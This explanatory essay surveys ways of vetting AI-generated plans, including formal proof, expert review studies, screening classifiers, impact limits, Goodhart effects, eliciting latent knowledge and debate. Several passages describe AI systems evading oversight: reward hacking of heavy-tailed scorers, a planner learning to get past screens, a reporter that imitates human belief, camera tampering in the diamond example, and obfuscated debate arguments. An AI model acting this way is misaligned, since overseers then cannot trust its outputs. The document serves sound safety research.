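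In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. The AI found a method that needs fewer and supplied a proof in Lean. Researchers published simpler proofs within days.

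In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the Lean proof came via Claude, but leaves discussion of it for a later post.

These proofs show that people can sometimes check what they could not find. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but Lean lets them check a proof of it without trusting the AI that found it. The simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result also suggest that Yudkowsky's argument gives too little weight to what reviewers can learn, sometimes very quickly, from seeing an answer.

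The 3-SAT result also slightly narrows the gap between checking and finding. Anyone can check a proposed set of values by going through the conditions once, and finding values that meet them all is easier than most experts believed. Finding them may still be much harder than checking them, since nobody has settled whether P equals NP.

Yudkowsky had already allowed this exception in his debate with Ngo. AI can now supply such proofs for very hard theorems, but nobody yet knows of a theorem whose proof would end the acute risk period.

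A proof about a treaty would have to start from assumptions about how governments behave. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but not that they are true. A theorem that some AI is safe would need a mathematical definition of "safe". Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means even though no one has proved it, but people have no such agreement about safety. A subtle mistake in the definition could make a valid proof worthless.

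In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic calls formal proof an important part of a portfolio but warns against claiming too much for it. He doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will have to deal with the remaining risks another way.

### Research proposals that nobody has carried out

A proposal for research on AI safety is much closer to what a planner would produce. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models can judge such proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

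Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would match 50 percent of the time.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
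| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

The last figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons. Strong confidence was also rare, occurring in 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. For most pairs of proposals, experienced researchers who had read and discussed them agreed with their colleagues no more often than they would have by chance.

If one proposal in each pair is better, two researchers who prefer different proposals can't both be right, so agreement of 53 percent means that the researchers chose the better proposal at most 76.5 percent of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, they would have chosen it about 62 percent of the time.

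More care could fix some of the disagreement. Based on transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17 percent of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9 percent to one not knowing about earlier work. But 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21 percent from differences in how much weight researchers gave to importance, novelty and practicality. Reviewers of a plan to end the acute risk period would disagree about the same things and have less past experience to settle them with.

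For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other, including pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time when it reasoned at length and 48 percent when it reasoned briefly. The other models did about as well as chance, with the lowest at 41 percent.

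Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those 18, the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues hid the question. Three newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*), with two scoring near chance and one below it.

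Critics pointed out that the comparison favours the humans, because they could discuss the proposals and the models couldn't. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, whereas reviewers of a treaty plan might have months. With only 92 pairs, a model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low.

The more basic limitation is that the labels record what researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes have been right. In Si and colleagues' study, expert reviewers rated AI-written ideas well above human ones until other researchers tried them. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,099 real research proposals for testing whether models can spot unsound methods in advance, has the same limitation because its labels had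 to come from what reviewers had written.

One AI model has beaten experts at choosing experiments when it could learn from the results. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight AI research tasks and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. But in *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed five small experiments each and had to pick the best before running any. There was no evidence that their picks were better than the experiment they had written down first.

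Plans are harder to judge when they are well written. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that researchers published the following year. Experts judged a sample without knowing which were AI-written, and they rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected chance of success. A reviewer who judged the AI proposals by how well they read would therefore overrate them.

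### What reviewers could check in each plan

Most plans mix parts that people can prove, parts they can try out and parts they can only judge. In the treaty, research and technology plans, the part that would end the danger is mostly of the last kind.

| Plan | People can prove | People can test on a small scale | People can only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | That a chip's reports are hard to forge, under stated assumptions | Whether inspectors find hidden chips | Whether governments comply for decades |
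| Research | That a training method has some mathematical property | Whether it corrects faults in current models | Whether it works on an AI that could take over |
| Technology | That software meets its specification | Whether an emulated animal behaves like the original | Whether people can trust emulated humans with great power |

Take the inspections in a treaty plan. If each inspection has a chance *d* of finding a secret data centre, and the inspections are independent, the chance that *k* inspections find it is

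1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ

If each inspection has a probability *d* = 0.3 of finding hidden chips, and the inspections are independent, ten inspections would find them 97 percent of the time. Anyone can check that calculation, and governments could estimate *d* by hiding some chips in their own country and sending inspectors to look for them. But a government that had learned how to fool one inspection could probably fool all ten, and then the chance of detection would stay near 30 percent or fall well below it. People vetting the plan would therefore have to judge whether the inspections would still be independent when an opponent is trying to defeat them.

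Nobody can test the whole treaty on a small scale to see whether China and the United States would still comply after twenty years, or whether sanctions against a third country would start a war. Diplomats can at least compare it with earlier arms control agreements. They could judge a treaty plan more easily if it relied on familiar motives than if it relied on the planner's unexplained prediction that a certain minister would give way.

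A research plan offers more to test. People can measure a method's effects on current models, as Chen and colleagues did, but not its effects on an AI capable of taking over.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's list, someone suggested asking a language model for an alignment textbook as good as one that ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's ability might write in twenty years. Experts would check the proofs, then reset the model and ask for more textbooks to compare with the first. A critic replied that most of the work in alignment is finding the right way to describe the problem, not proving things that are hard to prove, and that checking proofs can't show whether the description is right. Comparing several textbooks would expose careless mistakes, but not a mistaken assumption that all of them shared.

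With brain emulation, engineers could start with a worm that has 302 neurons, then move on to a fly and a mouse, comparing each emulation with a living animal. This would give them the kind of experience with similar tasks that Soares found lacking, at least for the engineering. Other technologies have no safe small version; a machine that copies itself, for example, could be dangerous the first time it works.

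At the speed in the Arbital example, an hour's trial would give emulated researchers more than a year of experience. People could find out within a few hours whether the emulations stayed sane for a few years, and within a day or two whether they stayed sane for a few decades. People would still have to judge what someone who had lived for centuries apart from everyone else would do with the power to stop all other AI development.

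## Why dangerous recommendations are hard to screen out

Expert review is slow, and the researchers who scored safety proposals for Baig and colleagues often disagreed about which proposals were better. People with many plans to vet would like to discard the dangerous ones automatically, before anyone spends months reviewing them. They might use a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories), a limit on how much a plan may change, or a fixed list of questions. AI companies already use classifiers to block requests for help with weapons, but plans for ending the acute risk period are much harder to sort.

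### Harmless wording

A classifier checks a plan's text, but the harm comes from carrying the plan out. Suppose a treaty plan contains the line "Inspectors arrive at the northern data centre on 3 March". Usually this would be a routine visit. If the data centre sits inside a missile base and the country's army is on alert that week, the visit could start a war. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases from that sentence, which is the same in both. In an argument about random plans, Bensinger also locates the danger in what a plan causes.

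Classifiers also wrongly flag careful plans. A careful treaty plan has to discuss smuggled chips, sabotage and what the coalition will do to a country that refuses to join, so it will look much more alarming than a plan to give every power station free control software, even though the software plan might be more dangerous. To sort plans by their consequences, a classifier would need a world model that can predict those consequences.

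Another option is to teach the screen what is known to be safe. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes "conservative" categories, which are simple but include as little as possible. If a program learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't, the simplest rule is "odd numbers", while a conservative rule is "odd numbers between 3 and 19". An AI that learned about burritos this way would make new ones much like those it had seen, so it would avoid making poisoned burritos without anyone having to show it one.

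A conservative screen would pass plans made of familiar steps and flag anything unusual for people to ask about. That would suit a routine inspection procedure better than a plan to end an acute risk period. Nobody has ended such a period before, so a plan that would do it is bound to be unfamiliar in some way, if only in how it combines its steps. The screen would either flag every useful plan or check the steps one at a time and miss their combined effect.

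### Large effects

People could also limit how much a plan may change, regardless of how it is worded. Arbital calls an AI "low-impact" if it avoids large bad effects partly by avoiding large effects of any kind. For example, an AI asked to fill a cauldron might build a self-replicating robot that fills the cauldron and then floods the surrounding towns. To prevent this, people could teach the AI that flooding towns is bad, along with everything else that is bad, or they could have it prefer a way of filling the cauldron that changes less. The second approach relies on the hope that "big" is much easier to define than "bad".

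A simple measure would pick some quantities *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, give each a weight *w*, and add up the differences that plan *p* makes:

impact(*p*) = *w*₁ × |*x*₁ with *p* − *x*₁ without *p*| + *w*₂ × |*x*₂ with *p* − *x*₂ without *p*| + …

The screen rejects any plan whose impact is above some limit. A plan to write a report passes easily. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require companies to move most of their advanced chips into monitored buildings and stop their largest training runs. Many researchers would have to change fields, possibly for decades. A strict limit would reject this treaty and any other plan that ends the acute risk period, because such a plan has to change what every AI developer in the world can do.

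Suppose people raise the impact limit until the treaty passes the low-impact test. A plan to seize the chips by force would move the same chips and stop the same training runs, so it might get nearly the same score. People could separate the two plans by giving deaths an enormous weight. But they would then be measuring harm, and would have to decide what they value and by how much, which the low-impact test was supposed to let them avoid.

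Comparing the plan's results with a world "without *p*" also counts its benefits against it. If AI would otherwise destroy civilization, the treaty's impact includes the survival of everyone it saves. If people instead compare the results with the world as it is today, the plan with the lowest impact is one that stops anything from changing. Arbital mentions an AI that freezes everything within reach as a known way for low-impact measures to fail. The AI might also alter people's brains so that they don't notice what it did, or cancel out the good it was asked to do, for example by arranging the treaty's halt and then helping someone to break it.

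Reviewers could exclude the changes they asked for and measure only the rest. This is an improvement, because a plan that stopped AI development and also overthrew two governments would stand out. But reviewers would still have to decide which changes they had asked for. A treaty that imposed a long halt would alter incomes, alliances and military planning, and reasonable people could disagree about whether each of these changes was part of the treaty or a side effect.

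Arbital also suggests preferring "abortable" plans, which people can quickly convert into low-impact plans at any time. If an AI is building tiny machines when someone presses the stop button, the machines have to stop too. A treaty is fairly abortable because governments can hand the chips back, but a halt that everyone can quickly abandon may not last long enough to help. A published method for brain emulation is much less abortable because nobody can withdraw it.

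One commenter on the Arbital page would rather have the AI learn from people's rejections of plans with huge side effects than define impact by hand. He considers it an empirical question how hard that is to learn. The reply is that an AI might seem to have learned the idea perfectly only because its tests resembled its training, and nobody would discover the error before the AI produced a high-stakes plan.

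### Questions nobody asks

Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) describes a plan that leads to disaster even though it works as promised and nobody lies about it. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to GPT-3, to design a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The user posts the working design online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the user never thought to ask whether people could easily turn the design into a bomb, and GPT-N would have said yes. Eventually somebody works out how, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

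Some people hope to make AI safer by restricting it to reversible actions. Wentworth objects that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI that shares none is nearly useless.

Wentworth argues that a checklist would still be missing questions even after someone who had heard the story added "Could someone turn this into a weapon?" Powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people to understand, which are also the problems where people are least likely to know what could go wrong. He compares an AI that merely does as it is told to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. A saw's dangers are obvious, though, and some saws stop when the blade touches skin. Wentworth wants AI designers to build in similar protection, because they would have to get it right only once, while users would have to ask the right questions every time.

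If users miss a vital question in 1 percent of cases, they have a 63 percent chance of missing at least one in a hundred uses. A critic in the comments replies that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, because people learn how accidents happen and build tools to prevent them. If the 1 percent risk halved with each use, the total risk from all future uses would stay below 2 percent. This is a good reply for technologies whose accidents leave people able to learn from them, but it doesn't help much with a plan that people carry out once, for the whole world.

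Another commenter doubts that a design is enough. A truck driver once built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb as a hobby, using public sources, yet home-made nuclear weapons are not widespread, because a bomb-maker also needs the materials and a way to hide them. Wentworth avoids this objection only by assuming that the generator is cheap and simple. A third reader considers the story an example of misuse rather than misalignment, and would respond by controlling who can use the AI. The distinction affects which remedy to choose, but the design would pass a screen for deception in either case.

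Training on human text might make the problem worse. One commenter imagines that 99 percent of the people who could invent the generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1 percent would publish. A model trained to predict published text would then write up the design like someone who had missed the danger, because those who noticed it published nothing.

One suggested remedy is an AI that helps a user get something only if it believes they want it and understand what it would lead to. It would keep talking to the garage owner until they understood that the neighbours could build bombs. The planner, which knows the design best, would then be responsible for finding the right question, but people would have to trust it to raise the subject.

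### Plans that are dangerous to read

Reviewers can usually assess a plan better by showing it to more people, but they can't share it freely if someone could use it to cause serious harm. For example, a plan to secure the world's software might begin with a list of ways to break into it, and people could still misuse that list after the reviewers rejected the plan.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a version of this problem in late 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them, and withheld their methods and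 the exact timing of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open about results that nobody could use right away. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company published an attack on some of the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, but carrying it out would take an astronomically powerful quantum computer.

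Even a warning without details can help an attacker. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency and two other government offices said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common families of encryption, was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Defenders could use this advice to decide what to replace, but attackers could also use it to decide where to look. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials and companies trying to warn the public without causing panic or helping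 adversaries, though cryptocurrency prices still plunged that week.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when people need time to repair a system, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, but her point about containment is hard to dispute, because if one laboratory's AI can find a weakness, another's probably will.

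Secrecy therefore mostly gains time, and its value depends on what people can do with that time. In this case, they can switch to the new standards, which rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But if a planner came up with something much worse, such as a weapon with no known defence, a few extra months might achieve little.

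Secrecy also weakens review. Cryptographers outside the companies can't examine the withheld findings to see whether the threat really is remote. People vetting a dangerous plan would also have to decide how widely to share it, since each extra reader might notice a mistake but might also leak the plan. If each of fifty readers had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 percent.

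### What a pass is worth

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, someone builds a screen that is right 95 percent of the time. How much people should trust a plan that passes depends heavily on what share of the screened plans were safe. The numbers in this example are invented.

A planner produces 1,000 plans that would all end the acute risk period. Only 20 are safe, and the other 980 would cause some catastrophe. The screen passes 95 percent of the safe plans, which is 19, and 5 percent of the dangerous ones, which is 49. So 68 plans pass, and only 19 of them, or 28 percent, are safe. The general rule is

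odds that a passed plan is safe = (safe plans ÷ dangerous plans) × (share of safe plans passed ÷ share of dangerous plans passed)

If 20 plans in 1,000 are safe, and the screen passes 95 percent of the safe plans and 5 percent of the dangerous ones, the odds that a passed plan is safe are 20/980 × 0.95/0.05, or about 0.39, which is a probability of 28 percent. For people to be 99 percent sure that a passed plan is safe, a screen that still passed 95 percent of the safe plans could pass only about 0.02 percent of the dangerous ones, or one in 5,000. Confirming such a low rate would require testing the screen on many thousands of plans already known to be dangerous.

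Adding a second screen looks like an easier way to get there, and it is if the two make their mistakes independently.

| Screens | Safe plans passed | Dangerous plans passed | Chance that a passed plan is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 18 | 2.5 | 88% |
| Three, with independent mistakes | 17 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Two, where the second passes half of the first one's false passes | 18 | 24.5 | 42% |
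| Two, with the same blind spots | 19 | 49 | 28% |

A second screen adds nothing if it has the same blind spots as the first, because it will pass and reject the same plans. Screens can easily share blind spots if their developers train them on the same examples or share the same mistaken belief. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, would have passed repeated tests for toxicity and flammability, even though they damage the ozone layer.

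Asking the planner for new plans until one passes doesn't help either. About one plan in fifteen passes the single screen, so people would soon have one that passed, but it would still have a 72 percent chance of being dangerous. If people trained the planner on the rejections, it might learn to get past the screen, as the models that Wen and colleagues trained got past their evaluators.

### Choosing the highest score

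Many screens would score each plan, and people would naturally want the one with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose this way should expect the plan to turn out worse than its score suggested, even if the scores are right on average. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and the highest-scoring plan has usually been overrated at least somewhat.

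In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so people who choose that option expect 0.85 and get nothing. With 1,000 worthless options, the highest estimate would be 3.24 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures that the effect shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because a plan that is far better than the others will usually get the highest estimate.

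Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as a disciplined form of scepticism. In the simplest case, where true values and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution,

best estimate = average + (score − average) × (variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors))

If plans' true values and the errors in scoring them vary equally, people should expect a high-scoring plan to be only half as far above average as its score. This correction doesn't change which plan ranks first when all plans are equally hard to score, but it can when some are harder, because it lowers their scores more. To apply it, people have to know how unreliable their scores are, and they have no past results from plans to end the acute risk period with which to estimate this.

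The disappointment is much more serious when very large errors are fairly common. Two people whose heights add up to 4.2 metres are probably both tall, but if two people's fortunes add up to $100 billion, one of them almost certainly has most of the money. Extreme values become rare quickly in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as height, and more slowly in a *heavy-tailed* one, such as wealth. Formally, *X* is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows.

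A plan's score is also a sum of two parts, its true value *V* and the scoring error *X*. If both are light-tailed like height, a very high score usually means that a plan is good and also somewhat overrated. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, a very high score almost always means an enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if *V* and *X* are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier,

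average *V* among plans that score at least *t* → average *V* among all plans, as *t* → ∞

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Here, people who demand a high enough score end up with plans no better on average than ones picked at random. A moderate threshold can still help, because the plans' average value may rise before falling back as the threshold increases. If the error in the scores is sufficiently light-tailed and there is no upper limit to how good a plan can be, raising the threshold keeps producing better plans on average.

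The table compares the two kinds of error, again with invented numbers. In the second column, all plans are equally good and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the third, one plan in 10,000 also has an error big enough to rank it above every plan without such an error.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner is a huge error |
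|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 63% |

An AI can compare far more plans than a committee can, so it is much more likely to find the rare plan whose score is badly wrong.

Keeping the planner close to a trusted starting point doesn't reliably prevent this. Developers often do so in training by subtracting from the reward a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original's. Suppose the original model would write a certain plan once in a million tries, and the scorer overrates that plan by 10,000 points. If the trained model writes it once in a thousand tries, its average score rises by about 10. The other 99.9 percent of its answers are as before, so the KL divergence is only about 0.006 and the penalty is tiny. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the scorer's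 errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the original and being no more useful.

They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The reward models scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random words and word fragments and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A deliberate search for text with extreme scores found nothing that a model could have easily exploited. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbot training, but both reward models were small, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and neither model had to judge a plan for the whole world.

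A scale from 1 to 10 would remove heavy tails, because no error could exceed 9 points. But it would also hide real differences, since a treaty that fails harmlessly and one that starts a nuclear war might both score 1.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies the same model to people who rate AI-written plans for making AI safe. If the model is roughly right, a large part of the problem is finding a way to judge these plans without ever making enormous mistakes. According to the post, a plan's true value (*V*) and the error in its rating (*X*) are also unlikely to be independent, because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to rate. A reviewer of the post argues that an expert may judge ordinary proposals well, but that the usual link between quality and rating breaks down completely if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. He wouldn't expect the resulting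 errors to look like random noise.

When the errors in plans' scores depend on how good the plans are, even light-tailed errors can be ruinous. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, scores are exact for very good and very bad plans but unreliable for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre plans, because errors can lift them above excellent ones. Dependence can also help, since a plan that comes with a formal proof may be both better than the others and easier to check.

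### Better odds and other evidence

The screening example assumed that 98 percent of effective plans are dangerous. That figure might fit a planner whose output is like a random draw, but a planner that has learned restraint from people could recommend dangerous plans much less often. The same screens would then give very different results.

| Safe plans before screening | Passed plans that are safe, one screen | Passed plans that are safe, two independent screens |
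|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 88% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

If half of the plans are safe before screening, one decent screen is nearly enough. The dispute about screening is therefore largely about how often planners propose safe plans, and getting them to do so more often may do more good than making screens slightly more accurate. Nobody knows what share of plans to end the acute risk period would be safe, and the share may differ between plans for an inspection scheme and plans for a brain scanner.

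A screen also doesn't have to make the final decision. In the original example, it reduces 1,000 plans to 68 and loses only one of the 20 safe ones, so reviewers have far less to read. They can then apply slower checks to those 68. Some results are easy to confirm at that stage. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is subtler, and experts still have to check it.

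The 49 dangerous plans that pass look safe by the screen's criteria, so a person who applies the same criteria will probably approve many of them too. A later check needs different evidence. A commenter on the Arbital page recalls researchers who trained a robot to put a block into a slot, using cameras to judge success. The robot learned to hold the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. As the commenter remembers it, the researchers fixed this by also measuring the positions of the robot's joints.

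## Using other AI systems to question a plan

An AI planner may have information about its plan that people can't find by screening the text. To predict the plan's outcome, the planner has to account for anything that would make the plan disastrous. People could try to uncover this information by questioning the planner, having another AI look for flaws in the plan, or examining the planner's reasoning and internal activity.

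### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that guards a diamond. It has so many moving parts that people can't work out how to operate them, so an AI does it:

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next.
2. People watch predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict their ratings.
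3. The AI searches for the actions with the best predicted rating and carries them out.

Suppose one sequence of actions keeps the thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond but leaves the camera showing a diamond on its pedestal. The two predicted videos look the same, so people give them the same rating, and the search won't rank the first sequence higher. Forecasts about a treaty plan can have the same weakness. The forecast "Inspectors will find no hidden chips in year ten" would be accurate if there were no hidden chips, but also if there were some and the inspectors looked in the wrong places.

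People could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that is sensible but don't want to rely on it, partly because a capable enough AI might find actions that fool all the cameras, and partly because people would be competing with the system they built to protect them.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes asking the AI itself about a plan's outcome. In its example, a predictor forecasts what a security camera would show if a plan to protect a diamond were carried out. If a thief would take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed one, a predictor that correctly forecasts the footage must somehow represent the tampering. The proposal therefore adds a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. If the reporter answers "no" when people ask whether the diamond would still be there, they can reject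 the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

The reporter is hard to train because people can only grade its answers in situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in those situations. A *direct translator* bases its answers on the information in the predictor, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

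| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people mark the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and the camera still shows it | No | Yes | No |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, and the two reporters give the same answers in both. If people sometimes mark answers wrongly, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

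Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then supply the correct answers. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who considers every trick a person might think of. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, perhaps through debates, so that they could label harder cases. But the predictor may have learned things in training that people could not feasibly learn, even with this help. People could also try to adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

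These arguments show only that training might produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They also find it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a network to answer, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

In 2021, researchers trying to find out what trained models believe hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page about a later project on the same problem, says there is still no surefire way to learn what a model believes, and the most common approach is some variation on asking it. Later researchers have made more progress by reading a model's internal activity directly, which gives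 people evidence besides its answers.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer and a less capable judge, human or AI, decides who is right. Training rewards the winner. In the version most relevant to plans, one AI makes a proposal and the other looks for flaws in it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A critic says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI traces the calculation step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a standard library. The AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version. A judge can look up the version in a minute without understanding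 the rest of the program.

The hope is that a flaw is easier to point out than to hide. If an argument divides into ten parts, each part into ten more, and so on for six levels, it has a million parts at the bottom. An AI critic that can identify the false part can lead the judge to it in six steps.

A critic may know that an argument's conclusion is wrong without knowing which part is false. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the mistake. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. An earlier solution had the argument's author write it out in full in a form people could judge, which gives up the main advantage of debate.

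Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the critic has to do:

1. The *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true. It doesn't have to find the false one.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

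If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities, and the prover loses because it cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has.

The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. Suppose a plan is safe only if 100 independent claims are all true, and each is 99.9 percent likely. The plan is then about 90 percent likely to be safe (0.999¹⁰⁰). If the estimator puts each claim at 99 percent, the figure drops to 37 percent, and the prover can win only by showing that the estimates are off by a fraction of a percentage point. An argument that depends so much on tiny differences is *unstable*, and the method rejects it. By contrast, suppose ten independent tests each have a 60 percent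 chance of exposing a fault. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.01 percent, rising only to 0.1 percent if each test's chance is really 50 percent. An honest prover can always win with a stable argument like this one, provided its subclaims are solvable.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the mistake. The corrected guarantee applies only on average over many questions, whereas people might carry out a plan to end the acute risk period just once. It also assumes that people can judge the small questions at the bottom. A treaty plan might have no stable argument in its favour, because so much can depend on what a few leaders decide. The method would then reject the plan even if it were safe.

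### How much critics help weaker judges

Early experiments found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is closer to vetting a plan, which reviewers can read for themselves, because it let the judge see everything. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, then argued for its answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree.

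The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's score on a 100-point scale. The score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Model that answered and criticized | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
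| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be chance. In the three pairs where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. When people vet a plan, wrongly approving it is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, so a judge can benefit from criticism of work it could not do. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

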